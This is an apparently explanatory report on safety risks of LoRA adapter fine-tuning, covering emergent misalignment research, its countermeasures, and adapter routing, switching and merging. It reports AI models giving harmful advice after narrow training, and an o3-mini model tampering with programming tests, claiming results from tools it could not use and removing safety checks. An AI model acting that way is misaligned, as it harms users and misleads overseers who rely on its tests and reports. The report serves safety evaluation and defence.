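The benefits office controls its own training and has clean data, so it should begin with varied refusals, lightly edited drafts and the lowest learning rate that still teaches the task. It should train at least three adapters with different seeds and compare their harmful-compliance rates with the base model's. If the adapters' rates are clearly higher, safety token regularisation is the easiest addition, because it needs only the model and data the office already has. If that fails, the next option is SaLoRA, which takes more work.

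A team that gets a finished adapter from a supplier can't retrain it so easily. It could try CSULoRA if both versions of the model are available, though the evidence so far comes from two small models. Any correction changes how the adapter performs its task, so the team would have to repeat its task tests as well as its safety tests.

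## When narrow training changes behaviour everywhere

An adapted model can keep refusing harmful requests and still give dangerous advice in response to harmless questions. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on subjects the examples didn't cover. Neither the harmful-compliance rate nor a test of the adapter's task measures this, so a team could approve an affected adapter without noticing the problem.

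### The insecure-code experiment

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes an effect the team first reported in February 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code. None of the requests mentioned security, and each answer was code with a security flaw, without comment or warning. On new coding requests, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as one would expect.

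The researchers then asked it eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world and what to do about boredom. A second model scored each answer for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. About 20% of the trained model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. One answer advised a user fed up with their husband to consider hiring a hitman. With GPT-4.1, about 50% of answers were misaligned.

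Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions behind the 20% figure because they produced interesting behaviour, and that the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance was only 6%. The 20% therefore isn't an estimate of what ordinary users would see.

Three control models help to narrow down the cause. One was trained on secure code, and another was trained to carry out harmful requests. The third was trained on the same insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. None showed similar broad misalignment. Since the third control was trained on the same flawed code, the flaws alone can't explain the result. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the intent the answers imply, because an assistant that inserts security holes into a user's program without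 warning looks malicious.

The third control also shows that this problem differs from the loss of refusals that harmless training can cause. The control model complied with harmful requests but otherwise behaved normally, while the insecure-code models typically still refused such requests.

Asking for the answer as a Python string also raised the rate of misaligned responses in every model fine-tuned on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected.

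### How small an adapter is enough

The insecure-code dataset had weak effects on small open models, which made the phenomenon hard to study. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues dealt with this by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI paper by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, reports that Turner and Soligo's team found that models with as few as 14 billion parameters could give 40% misaligned answers while staying 99% coherent. Coherence matters because a model damaged by training may say alarming things at random, whereas these models were answering the questions.

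Turner and colleagues also produced the effect in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, and with a rank-1 LoRA on a single weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, such an adapter has 8,192 weights and can change the matrix's output only along one direction, so choosing a small rank does not prevent the effect.

If one pattern is enough, different misaligned models might share it. Soligo and colleagues tested this in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo's team took the difference between a model's average activations on misaligned answers and on aligned ones. Adding the resulting direction to an aligned model's activations made the model misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them behave better.

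*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports limits to this sharing. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the directions from training on medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The directions from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction instead raised them to 15.3%. A developer therefore can't rely on one stored "misalignment direction" to repair every adapter.

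### Why a general change is easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could in principle learn to give bad advice only about medicine. Soligo and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) that training favours a change that also affects behaviour outside medicine, because that change is smaller.

A simplified example shows how narrow training can change behaviour elsewhere. Suppose a rank-1 adapter takes two features of a question as input: whether the user wants advice, and whether the subject is medicine. A request for medical advice has the values (1, 1) and a request for advice about money has (1, 0). The adapter multiplies the values by two weights and adds the results, and training pushes this sum to 1 on medical questions. The weights (0, 1) achieve this and leave money questions at 0. The weights (0.5, 0.5) also achieve it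 and are smaller (their squares sum to 0.5 instead of 1), but they give money questions a score of 0.5. Gradient descent that starts from zero and uses only medical questions raises both weights equally, so it ends at (0.5, 0.5), the more general solution.

To force the narrow solution, Soligo and colleagues penalised the model for changing its behaviour outside the training domain. The loss becomes

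L = L_task + λD

where L_task is the ordinary training loss, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the base model's token probabilities and the adapted model's on questions from other domains. D is zero if the two models agree exactly. If the base model gives a safe next word 90% and a harmful one 10%, and the adapted model gives each 50%, D is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

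The penalty suppressed the broad misalignment, so a narrow solution does exist. According to the summary in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), the general solution needed a smaller change in the weights and was more stable than the narrow one, and a little further training without the penalty made the misalignment spread again. The same happens in the two-feature example if further training pushes the sum on medical questions above 1. Starting from (0, 1), training on medical questions alone then raises both weights equally, which also raises the score on money questions.

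Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a narrow solution by changing the learning schedule in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They found no strong run that kept better general behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. An untested schedule might still work, but the result fits the view that ordinary training won't reach the narrow solution unaided.

### Personas as an explanation

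The size argument doesn't explain why a model has a feature for general bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues looked for one with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They compared 2.1 million features in GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice, and selected the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then added or subtracted each one to see whether it changed the model's behaviour.

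The feature with the strongest effect was named the "toxic persona" because it was most active on pretraining text that quoted morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. Several other strong features involved sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model many characters, some of whom give bad advice on every subject. Training on bad car maintenance advice strengthens one of these characters because that reduces the training loss, and the character's other behaviour becomes more likely too. This fits the size argument, because strengthening an existing character should take a smaller change than learning a fault confined to cars. Two other results also agree with it. Betley and colleagues found the effect in a model that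 had only been through pretraining, so alignment training can't be the sole cause. Wang and colleagues produced it in OpenAI's o3-mini with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers without giving the model bad text to copy. The model's written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

Chen, Arditi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a simpler method in Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors. They ran a model with instructions to be evil and again with instructions to be helpful, then subtracted the average activations of the helpful runs from those of the evil runs to get an "evil" vector. Narrow training on bad data moved models' activations along such vectors.

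Li, Dai and colleagues reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They took 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer harmfully, and measured how far each was from the training data in the original model's activations. The trained model's answers tended to be more harmful for prompts closer to the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, calculated after grouping similar prompts, which smooths out much of the variation. When they instead instructed models to be evil, the average correlation on a wider set of prompts was close to zero.

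That is good evidence against a complete change of character, but not against any role for personas. Training could strengthen a bad character everywhere, but most in contexts similar to the training data. In the two-feature example, a question that is half medical, with values (1, 0.5), scores 0.75, between the money question's 0.5 and the medical question's 1. For an adapter, the riskiest requests are therefore those that resemble the training data, even when their subject is different.

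### Replications on newer and larger models

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result on GPT-4o and then trained rank-32 adapters for 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters. They compared each insecure-code model with one trained on secure code, using 240 prompts and two random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, while three others did with one. Larger models were more susceptible, and no model under 200 billion parameters was affected consistently.

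Other training data can affect much smaller models, as Turner and colleagues had already shown. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained LoRA adapters for eight open models on 13 datasets, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour after removing test questions from the training domain. For each behaviour, they calculated

Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

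where r is the share of answers that show the behaviour. If deception rises from 50% of answers to 60%, Δ is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2.

| Model | Average Δ, all behaviours | Δ for deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
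| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Model size had no clear effect. The two newest models changed least on average, but Gemma 4 still showed a large increase in deception. Ministral also lost 6.7 points of general ability, so some of its score may reflect that loss rather than misalignment.

The result for Qwen3.8 27B is the most encouraging, but it is hard to interpret. Its adapters had learned from the data, yet its overall rate of bad behaviour rose only from 13.5% to 13.7%. Domingues and colleagues suggest that its unusual design may be responsible, since 48 of its 64 layers mix information between tokens through a mechanism that their adapters did not change. They also trained each combination only once, at a learning rate of 0.00001, which is a tenth of the lowest rate suggested for the benefits office. A developer who trains Qwen3.8 harder, or adapts more of it, should test it like any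 other model.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is brittle and depends heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data. Together, the replications show that the effect is real but that many combinations of model and data don't produce it. Finding no effect in one adapter is therefore weak evidence about the next one trained on the same base model.

### Ordinary mistakes and rewarded cheating

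Most of these datasets are deliberately bad, and a normal business wouldn't train on thousands of harmful answers. Good data in the same form seems safe. When Domingues and colleagues trained on the same prompts with good answers, they measured almost no change.

Training on real mistakes has also caused less misalignment than training on invented ones. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on vulnerable functions from public code repositories and on people's wrong answers to maths problems. Misaligned answers appeared only as the model became incoherent. Once they excluded checkpoints with too many incoherent answers, misalignment was below 1% for every human-written dataset.

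Training data doesn't have to look harmful to cause emergent misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced it with answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, but not with answers that expressed popular ones. Harmless data can also worsen a base model that already behaves slightly badly. Wang and colleagues started with a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer everything, and 7% of its answers were already misaligned. Training on some harmless human-written datasets raised this share as much as threefold, mostly in the areas where the model was already at fault. Training a further adapter on a deliberately permissive model carries the same risk.

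A careful developer is more likely to cause broad changes in behaviour by rewarding cheating, for example by giving full marks for citing an irrelevant rule. Wang and colleagues studied an o3-mini model that had learned to pass programming tasks by tampering with the tests. By the end of training, it did this about 80% of the time. It gave no misaligned answers on the main set of questions, but it was more likely than a non-cheating version to state results from tools it couldn't use and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its objective. GPT-4o showed the same two changes after training on 6,000 examples of cheating.

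MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that reward hacking in Anthropic's own production reinforcement learning led to emergent misalignment. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues report in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the model still misbehaved in some contexts after later alignment training.

### Countermeasures and what they leave behind

#### Removing bad data

Checking the examples is the first step. Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad answers in a set of 6,000 and found that misalignment appeared at 25% when the bad answers were subtly wrong health advice, and at 75% when they were insecure code. An office's error rate of 3% is well below both.

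Dubiński and colleagues showed that such thresholds can be misleading. They trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, and it gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But when they asked for answers as a Python string, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Some misalignment appeared even with 5% insecure code. They call this conditional misalignment because the model behaves badly only when something in the prompt resembles the bad training data. Removing most of the bad examples may therefore hide the effect of the rest.

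A developer can use persona vectors to look for training data that would look harmless to a human reader, such as the odd musical tastes. The developer runs the base model over each training example, measures how far the model's activations lie along the "evil" vector, and reads the examples with the highest scores. Wang and colleagues provide indirect support for this method. Their toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although they still measured 0% misalignment on their test. But they measured the model after training, so the result supports checking a finished adapter more directly than screening individual examples. A low score on one vector also can't rule out other faults.

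#### Changing the training

Kaczér and colleagues compared several methods on Qwen2.5 7B, using bad code and bad legal, medical and security advice. These are averages over the four datasets:

| Method | Misaligned, general questions | Incoherent, general questions | Bad answers in the training domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% |
| Steering with an "evil" vector | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% |
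| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% |
| 5% random good examples | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% |
| 5% selected good examples | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% |

A high figure in the last column means the adapter still learned what it was trained to do, which a developer with a legitimate task would want.

The KL penalty worked well against misalignment but blocked some learning. Kaczér and colleagues applied it to the training data, so it also limited the intended change. With the penalty, the model did not learn arithmetic with swapped symbols at all, while ordinary training reached 30 to 38%. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew. Applying the penalty only to prompts from outside the training data, as Soligo and colleagues did, should interfere less with the task, but the developer has to keep the penalty on in any later training.

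Steering adds the "evil" vector to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. The vector already supplies the bad behaviour, so training builds less of it into the weights. Steering gave the lowest rate of misalignment, but failed badly with reinforcement learning. A small model that normally improved from 66% to 91% on school maths fell to 38% under strong steering.

Mixing in good examples had the fewest drawbacks. Kaczér and colleagues selected answers to which an aligned model assigned a much higher probability than deliberately misaligned models did, and left out refusals. The misaligned models were trained on data from other domains, so the method doesn't require knowing in advance what is wrong with the new data. However, the reported averages pool three question formats and could hide a higher rate of misaligned answers in the format closest to the training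 data. Experiments by Dubiński and colleagues suggest checking that format separately.

#### Inoculation prompting

Tan and colleagues put an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour before every training example, and leave it out when the model is in use. For example, they trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but still replied in English.

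Their explanation is that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so there is less pressure to change the model in general. The instruction has to describe the behaviour. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment from training on insecure code, cheating and unpopular tastes. With insecure code, an instruction that described a coding assistant but didn't mention errors didn't help. Their explanation would also account for why Betley and colleagues saw no broad effect when users had asked for the insecure code.

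Inoculated models can still show the behaviour, however. Dubiński and colleagues brought it back in GPT-4.1 with harmless system prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts did not have this effect on the original model. In another experiment, even an instruction not to adopt unexpected characters brought back a persona that inoculation had suppressed. Training on the model's own outputs reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts revive the behaviour most strongly when their activations are closest to those of the inoculation context. Operators routinely write system prompts that ask for honesty, so a team that uses inoculation has to test the adapter with the exact system prompt it will use in deployment.

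*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested teaching the association in a stage before the risky training. General misalignment fell from 41% to 17%, about the same as with inoculation prompting, but inoculation prompting did better inside the training domain.

#### Repairing the model or stopping sooner

Further training on good examples can reduce misalignment very quickly. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. Training it on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, so the good examples don't have to come from the same domain as the bad ones.

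Recovery may be slower than it appears. In *An Emergent Mirage*, an apparently instant recovery depended largely on differences in response length between the good and bad examples. Dubiński and colleagues also found that, after training on 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python format, about ten times its rate on standard questions. For an adapter, discarding the weights and retraining on corrected data is usually safer than repairing them, since the base model is still intact.

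Stopping training earlier has even smaller drawbacks. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during training and found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of the seven affected runs, the last checkpoint without significant misalignment had at least 90% of the final skill. Betley and colleagues had been more doubtful, because their Qwen model's skill continued to improve after misalignment had begun. Both results allow for early stopping if the developer can accept slightly less skill. "Without significant misalignment" only means that the test found no clear difference, so misalignment that is small or appears only under certain conditions could remain.

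The benefits office already saves eight checkpoints, so it can test each one with a set of general questions before choosing. It should ask each question once on its own and once with a request for the four-line format, because any misalignment the training has caused is most likely to appear in answers in that format.

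## Selecting, switching and merging adapters

Suppose the benefits office now has three adapters for the same base model. One writes the four-line answers, another turns a claimant's question into a search query, and a third removes personal details from documents. The office could select one adapter for each request, or switch between them during a conversation. It could also mix them, using a small trained component to set how strongly each one acts on a piece of text. Or it could merge them permanently into one set of weights.

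If the office selects or switches adapters, the model runs with at most one adapter at a time, and the office can test each case in advance. Mixing or merging adapters produces weights that nobody has trained or tested as a whole.

### Serving many adapters from one base model

The adapters can share one copy of the base model because LoRA keeps its matrices separate from the frozen ones. When a server handles a batch of requests, it multiplies all the inputs by W together, then adds γBAx to each request's result, using the A and B from that request's adapter. Twelve rank-32 adapters add less than 2.5 gigabytes to an 8-billion-parameter model of about 16 gigabytes.

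According to *LoRA Adapters*, a guide to the widely used serving program vLLM, a request names an adapter as if it were a separate model. The server can process that request alongside others for the base model or for different adapters. Shekar and Krishnan served 30 adapters this way from a single 48-gigabyte graphics card. In a small test, keeping the adapters in the computer's main memory until they were needed changed the total time by less than 5%, because generating the text took most of that time.

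### Choosing an adapter for each request

The current step in a program often determines which adapter to use. When the office's assistant is about to search the guidance, for example, the program can call the rewriting adapter by name. A router is necessary only when users can type any kind of request into the same box.

Shekar and Krishnan use the base model as the router. It reads a short description of each adapter and picks one, so adding an adapter requires a new description but no further training. With 30 adapters available, the router chose a suitable one for 59 of 60 hand-picked requests, or 98.3% (95% confidence interval roughly 91 to 99.7%), compared with 31.7% for keyword matching. Where several adapters overlapped, any of them counted as correct.

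On full benchmarks, the routed system scored within about 5 points of what the right adapter scored when used directly, such as 39.7% against 41.7% on SQL queries. It routed best when a request contained a telltale word such as "redact". Without such words, it usually sent the request to the base model, which is often what the user would want. Sometimes it chose an adapter for a different task that looked similar.

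Users can reword a request to get past a router, so the office should run its harmful test requests directly on every adapter, including those the router would normally send elsewhere.

An agent (a model that works through a task in many steps) can also choose its own adapters during the task. *Agents unlock new capabilities through Switching LoRA Adapters as a Tool (SLAaaT)* (2026) reports that a Qwen model sometimes chose better than a fixed rule based on file types. The experiment used two adapters, synthetic tasks and one training seed, so it is weak evidence about how well a model would choose from a library of twelve.

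### Switching during a conversation

#### Why an ordinary LoRA has to read everything again

Every attention layer computes a key and a value for each token. The key helps determine how relevant the token is to later tokens, and the value holds the information it passes to them. The model stores both in the KV cache, so when it processes a new token, it computes only that token's key and value and reuses the stored ones for earlier tokens.

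If x is the layer's input for a token, the base model's key is W_K x. With an ordinary LoRA adapter, it is

(W_K + Δ_K)x

where Δ_K is the adapter's update to the key matrix. The keys stored by the base model are therefore wrong for the adapted model. Leaving the key and value matrices alone wouldn't solve the problem, because a change to one layer alters the inputs to all the layers after it. The server has to run the whole conversation through the adapted model before that model can write its first word, and do so again for the next adapter.

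#### Activated LoRA

*Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by applying the adapter only from a short trigger sequence onwards. Tokens before the trigger keep the base model's keys and values, and tokens from the trigger onwards get the adapted ones. Because a token can only draw on the tokens before it, applying the adapter doesn't change the results for the earlier text, so the stored ones can be reused.

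Suppose the conversation is 8,000 tokens long and the trigger adds 10. An ordinary LoRA has to process all 8,010 tokens, and its attention work grows with 8,010², or about 64 million. With activated LoRA (aLoRA), the attention work grows with 8,000 × 10, or 80,000. The overall speedup is much smaller than the ratio of these numbers because the adapter still has to write its answer.

The base model can also reuse an adapter's cache. If an adapter checks a user's message before the base model answers it, the base model doesn't have to process the message again. Several adapters can check the same answer from one cache. The base model must still process any text an adapter has written, but that text is usually short.

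Greenewald and colleagues timed aLoRA against LoRA on seven models of up to 14 billion parameters. The base model wrote a 256-token answer, and an adapter then wrote a 16-token assessment of it. With 250-token prompts, the assessment was 2 to 7 times faster with aLoRA than with LoRA. With the longest prompts, it was more than 20 times faster for most models and up to 35 times faster for one.

Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) built the method into vLLM and report that the adapter's step ran up to 58 times faster with prompts of 65,000 tokens (*Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*). vLLM normally labels each stored block of text with the adapter that processed it, so that no other adapter reuses it by mistake. Their version omits this label for text before the trigger. The advantage shrinks when many long requests fill the cache, because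 the server then overwrites blocks it could have reused.

#### What activated LoRA costs in accuracy

An ordinary LoRA can change how the model processes the conversation, for instance by picking out details needed later. An aLoRA adapter has to work with the conversation as the base model processed it. Greenewald and colleagues found that an aLoRA sometimes needs a higher rank to do well, though never above 32 in their experiments.

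Across seven tasks and four models, the median difference in accuracy between LoRA and aLoRA adapters was zero, and the mean was 0.6 points in favour of LoRA. But some individual differences were very large, in both directions. With Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA scored 86.1% on a task about altered Hindi sentences and aLoRA only 35.2%, while on a question-writing task LoRA scored 52.0% and aLoRA 88.9%. Some datasets were small, which makes individual scores noisy, but a developer still can't assume that switching to aLoRA will leave performance on a particular task unaffected.

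They also retrained IBM's adapters for answering questions from documents, and trained a detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals:

| Adapter | Measure | LoRA | aLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Average error on a 0 to 9 scale | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Answerability, single questions | F1 (combines precision and recall) | 77.4% | 82.2% |
| Answerability, conversations | F1 | 86.1% | 86.2% |
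| Question rewriting | Relevant passages in the top 20 results | 76% | 74% |
| Jailbreak detection | Jailbreaks caught | 89.8% | 86.3% |
| Jailbreak detection | False alarms | 1.1% | 1.3% |

The share of jailbreaks missed rises from 10.2% to 13.7%, or by about a third. Greenewald and colleagues describe the difference in jailbreak detection as very small, but it matters if the detector is the main protection. For the other adapters, the speed is probably worth the small losses.

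#### Reusing the cache with ordinary adapters

A developer with ordinary LoRA adapters might let them use the base model's cache, even though it doesn't match their own. Rajput (2026) tried this with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*. With 8,000 tokens of context, the first word appeared after 30 milliseconds instead of 486, not counting the time to build the cache.

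With the shortcut, accuracy on school maths problems fell from 54.4% to 49.8%. On questions about supplied documents, the score fell from 69.4 to 62.8 with 2,000 tokens of context and from 72.5 to 67.9 with 8,000. A second maths adapter, trained with a different seed, lost only 0.8 points, so the loss is hard to predict. The maths answers also became longer and took more time to finish. The shortcut could be a reasonable temporary measure for tasks where a few more errors are acceptable.

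### Granite Switch

In May 2026, IBM released Granite Switch, which combines these ideas in a single package. *Granite Switch 4.1 8B Preview* describes one model file that contains the 8-billion-parameter Granite 4.1 and twelve adapters. IBM also offers 3- and 30-billion-parameter versions. Five of the adapters help with answering questions from documents, three check answers and show where they came from, and four deal with safety, facts and compliance with written policies. One of them is the requirement checker that raised the 3B model's accuracy from 51% to 84%.

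Each adapter has its own control token, which the software puts into the prompt to select it. An extra attention layer at the start of the model, called the switching layer, detects these tokens and assigns a number to every position in the text. Zero selects the base model alone, and any other number selects an adapter. If the fourth adapter's token follows three ordinary tokens, the numbers are 0, 0, 0, 4, 4 and so on. All later layers use the number to add the selected adapter's weights at that position.

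Only one adapter is active for any stretch of text. Without a control token, the model behaves as plain Granite 4.1. An office could therefore have the base model write everything the claimant sees and use adapters only to prepare searches and check answers. The adapters would then have no direct effect on the base model's refusals, although a bad search query could still lead to a bad answer.

IBM's *Granite Switch* compares the speed of two versions of the same model, one with aLoRA adapters and one with ordinary LoRA adapters. With aLoRA, 73% of the text the model needed was already in the cache, and the first token took 0.64 seconds on average. With LoRA, only 7% was in the cache, and the first token took 2.08 seconds. This roughly threefold speedup is a better guide to an ordinary series of short steps than a figure from a 65,000-token prompt.

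IBM says that developers can train and test the adapters independently and combine them without losing accuracy. The design largely supports this, because each adapter processes earlier text using only the base model's stored results, not another adapter's. But adapters still use text that other adapters produce, so errors can carry over. If the rewriting adapter drops "not" from a question, the answerability adapter may correctly judge the altered question instead of the original.

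If the software converted a user's typed text into real control tokens, the user could choose the adapter. The operator should block this conversion and test that the block works.

### Mixing adapters with learned weights

Some requests need more than one skill at the same moment. A mixed model computes

Wx + g₁ΔW₁x + g₂ΔW₂x + …

where each ΔW is one adapter's full update, and each g is a number that a trained component, called a gate, sets according to the text. *AdaFuse* (2026) does this for each token, typically with two adapters active. Its gate decides once, at the first layer, and all the layers use that decision, which lets the server load the chosen adapters in one operation instead of layer by layer.

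*LoRA on the Go* (2025) sets the weights once for each input and combines up to 20 adapters. It argues that the adapters rarely interfere with each other because unrelated ones receive weights close to zero, and it cites stable benchmark results as evidence. The benchmarks cover tasks such as translation and question answering, so they don't measure whether a particular mixture weakens refusals.

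Mixing adapters also makes bad output harder to trace. Shekar and Krishnan point out that a system that calls adapters by name leaves a record of which one produced each piece of text. With a mixture, an operator can log the weights but can't attribute a bad sentence to one adapter.

### Merging adapters permanently

Merging fixes the proportions in advance and adds the updates to the base model:

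W' = W + w₁ΔW₁ + w₂ΔW₂

The developer chooses w₁ and w₂, and setting both to one half gives a plain average. The merged model needs no router or gate.

Adapters interfere when their updates affect the same features of the text. If one adapter raises the score of an opening word and the other lowers it, the merged model does neither task properly. Averaging two adapters also halves each update, even where the other adapter makes no change. The problem grows across layers, because the merged early layers pass on activations that neither adapter was trained on. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) cites earlier evidence that adapters whose weights point in very similar directions merge poorly.

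#### Averaging the products or the factors

A LoRA file holds the two factors B and A, not their product, and it is tempting to average the files directly. That gives a different model. Take the smallest possible adapters, with one number for each factor:

| | B | A | Product BA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Adapter 2 | −1 | 3 | −3 |
| Average of each column | 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 |

The average of the two updates is −0.5. Averaging the factors first gives 0.5 × 2, or 1, which even has the opposite sign. Multiplying out the averaged factors shows why:

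¼(2×1 + 2×3 + (−1)×1 + (−1)×3) = ¼(2 + 6 − 1 − 3) = 1

The 2 and the −3 are the adapters' own updates, scaled by a quarter instead of a half. The 6 and the −1 are cross terms that combine one adapter's B with the other's A, and neither was trained. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) gives the same expansion for full matrices and merges the products for this reason. With twelve adapters there are 132 cross terms.

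Two adapters can also have the same effect but different factors. For example, the factor pairs (2, 1) and (−2, −1) both have a product of 2, but averaging them factor by factor gives (0, 0). *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reduces this cancellation by rotating the adapters' factors into a common orientation before averaging them.

The cross terms aren't always harmful in practice. *Mostly Reading* (2026) compared methods that gave the adapters' own updates equal strength. On adapters trained to hold the contents of documents, the version with cross terms did about as well as averaging the products, or slightly better. On eight image tasks, it did about ten points worse. Averaging the products is the safer default, because the developer at least knows what the merged update contains.

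The sum of two rank-32 updates can have a rank of up to 64. A developer can store the sum exactly by placing the factors side by side, which *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) calls concatenation. To keep the file small, the developer can instead approximate the sum with the closest rank-32 matrix, which loses some detail. *Latent Merger* (2026) does this for one of its comparisons.

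#### Methods that try to reduce interference

TIES, a merging method from 2023, deletes the smallest entries of each update, chooses the dominant sign at each position and averages only the entries with that sign. If three adapters have the values 0.4, 0.5 and −0.3 at one position, the plain average is 0.2, but TIES drops the negative value and averages the other two to get 0.45. DARE (2024) deletes entries at random before merging and scales up the rest to compensate. If a quarter of an adapter's entries remain, DARE multiplies them by four.

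In *Mostly Reading*, TIES scored within 0.041 of plain averaging of the updates, and tuning the merging weights brought no improvement, so a developer may as well start with the plain average.

TIES also has a drawback for safety because it favours larger changes. If a task adapter makes large changes and a safety adapter makes small ones, TIES may discard the safety adapter's changes wherever the two disagree. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends TIES for merging models with conflicting values because it preserves the dominant signal, but that signal comes from the larger changes.

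### Merging preferences

Merging is more attractive for preferences, because people want them in many combinations. In *Personalized Soups*, an early example, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained a separate model for each of several preferences, such as short or detailed answers, and merged the weights to suit each user. With ten preferences that each have two options, a developer would train 20 adapters instead of a separate model for each of the 1,024 combinations.

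Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness can conflict more seriously than length and tone, which are fairly easy to compromise on. The 2026 survey reports that models merged in intermediate proportions often beat both originals on overall preference scores. But an overall score can hide a loss. If helpfulness rises by 10 points and harmlessness falls by 4, their average still rises by 3.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merges aligned models back towards their pretrained versions to improve calibration, the part of honesty that concerns how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, the safety scores of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B fell as the share of pretrained weights rose, and levelled off at about 43 to 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed roughly flat. The paper merges whole models, but scaling down an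 adapter that supplies alignment would raise the same concern about safety.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* argues that such merges add no new risk, because a merge is at least as safe as the pretrained model, which anyone can already download. This may be a fair point about the risk to the public, but it doesn't apply to an office that replaces an aligned assistant with a merged one, since its claimants would otherwise have had the aligned model. Mixing two sets of weights also doesn't guarantee behaviour somewhere between that of the two models.

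If the office lets claimants adjust an assistant's style, it should offer a few fixed settings and test each one. A slider for every preference would let claimants create merged models that nobody had tested.

### How many combinations need testing

Twelve adapters form 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs and 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 non-empty sets. If a full round of safety tests takes 20 minutes, testing every set would take 57 days and cover only one mixture for each set. A gate that can set the twelve weights in steps of 10%, with a total of 100%, can produce 352,716 mixtures.

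Most of this testing is unnecessary when only one adapter is active at a time. There are then only 13 sets of weights to test (the base model alone and the base model with each adapter), which takes a little over four hours. A team that merges three adapters once, in fixed proportions, has to test only that merged model and any other merged models it considered and might go back to.

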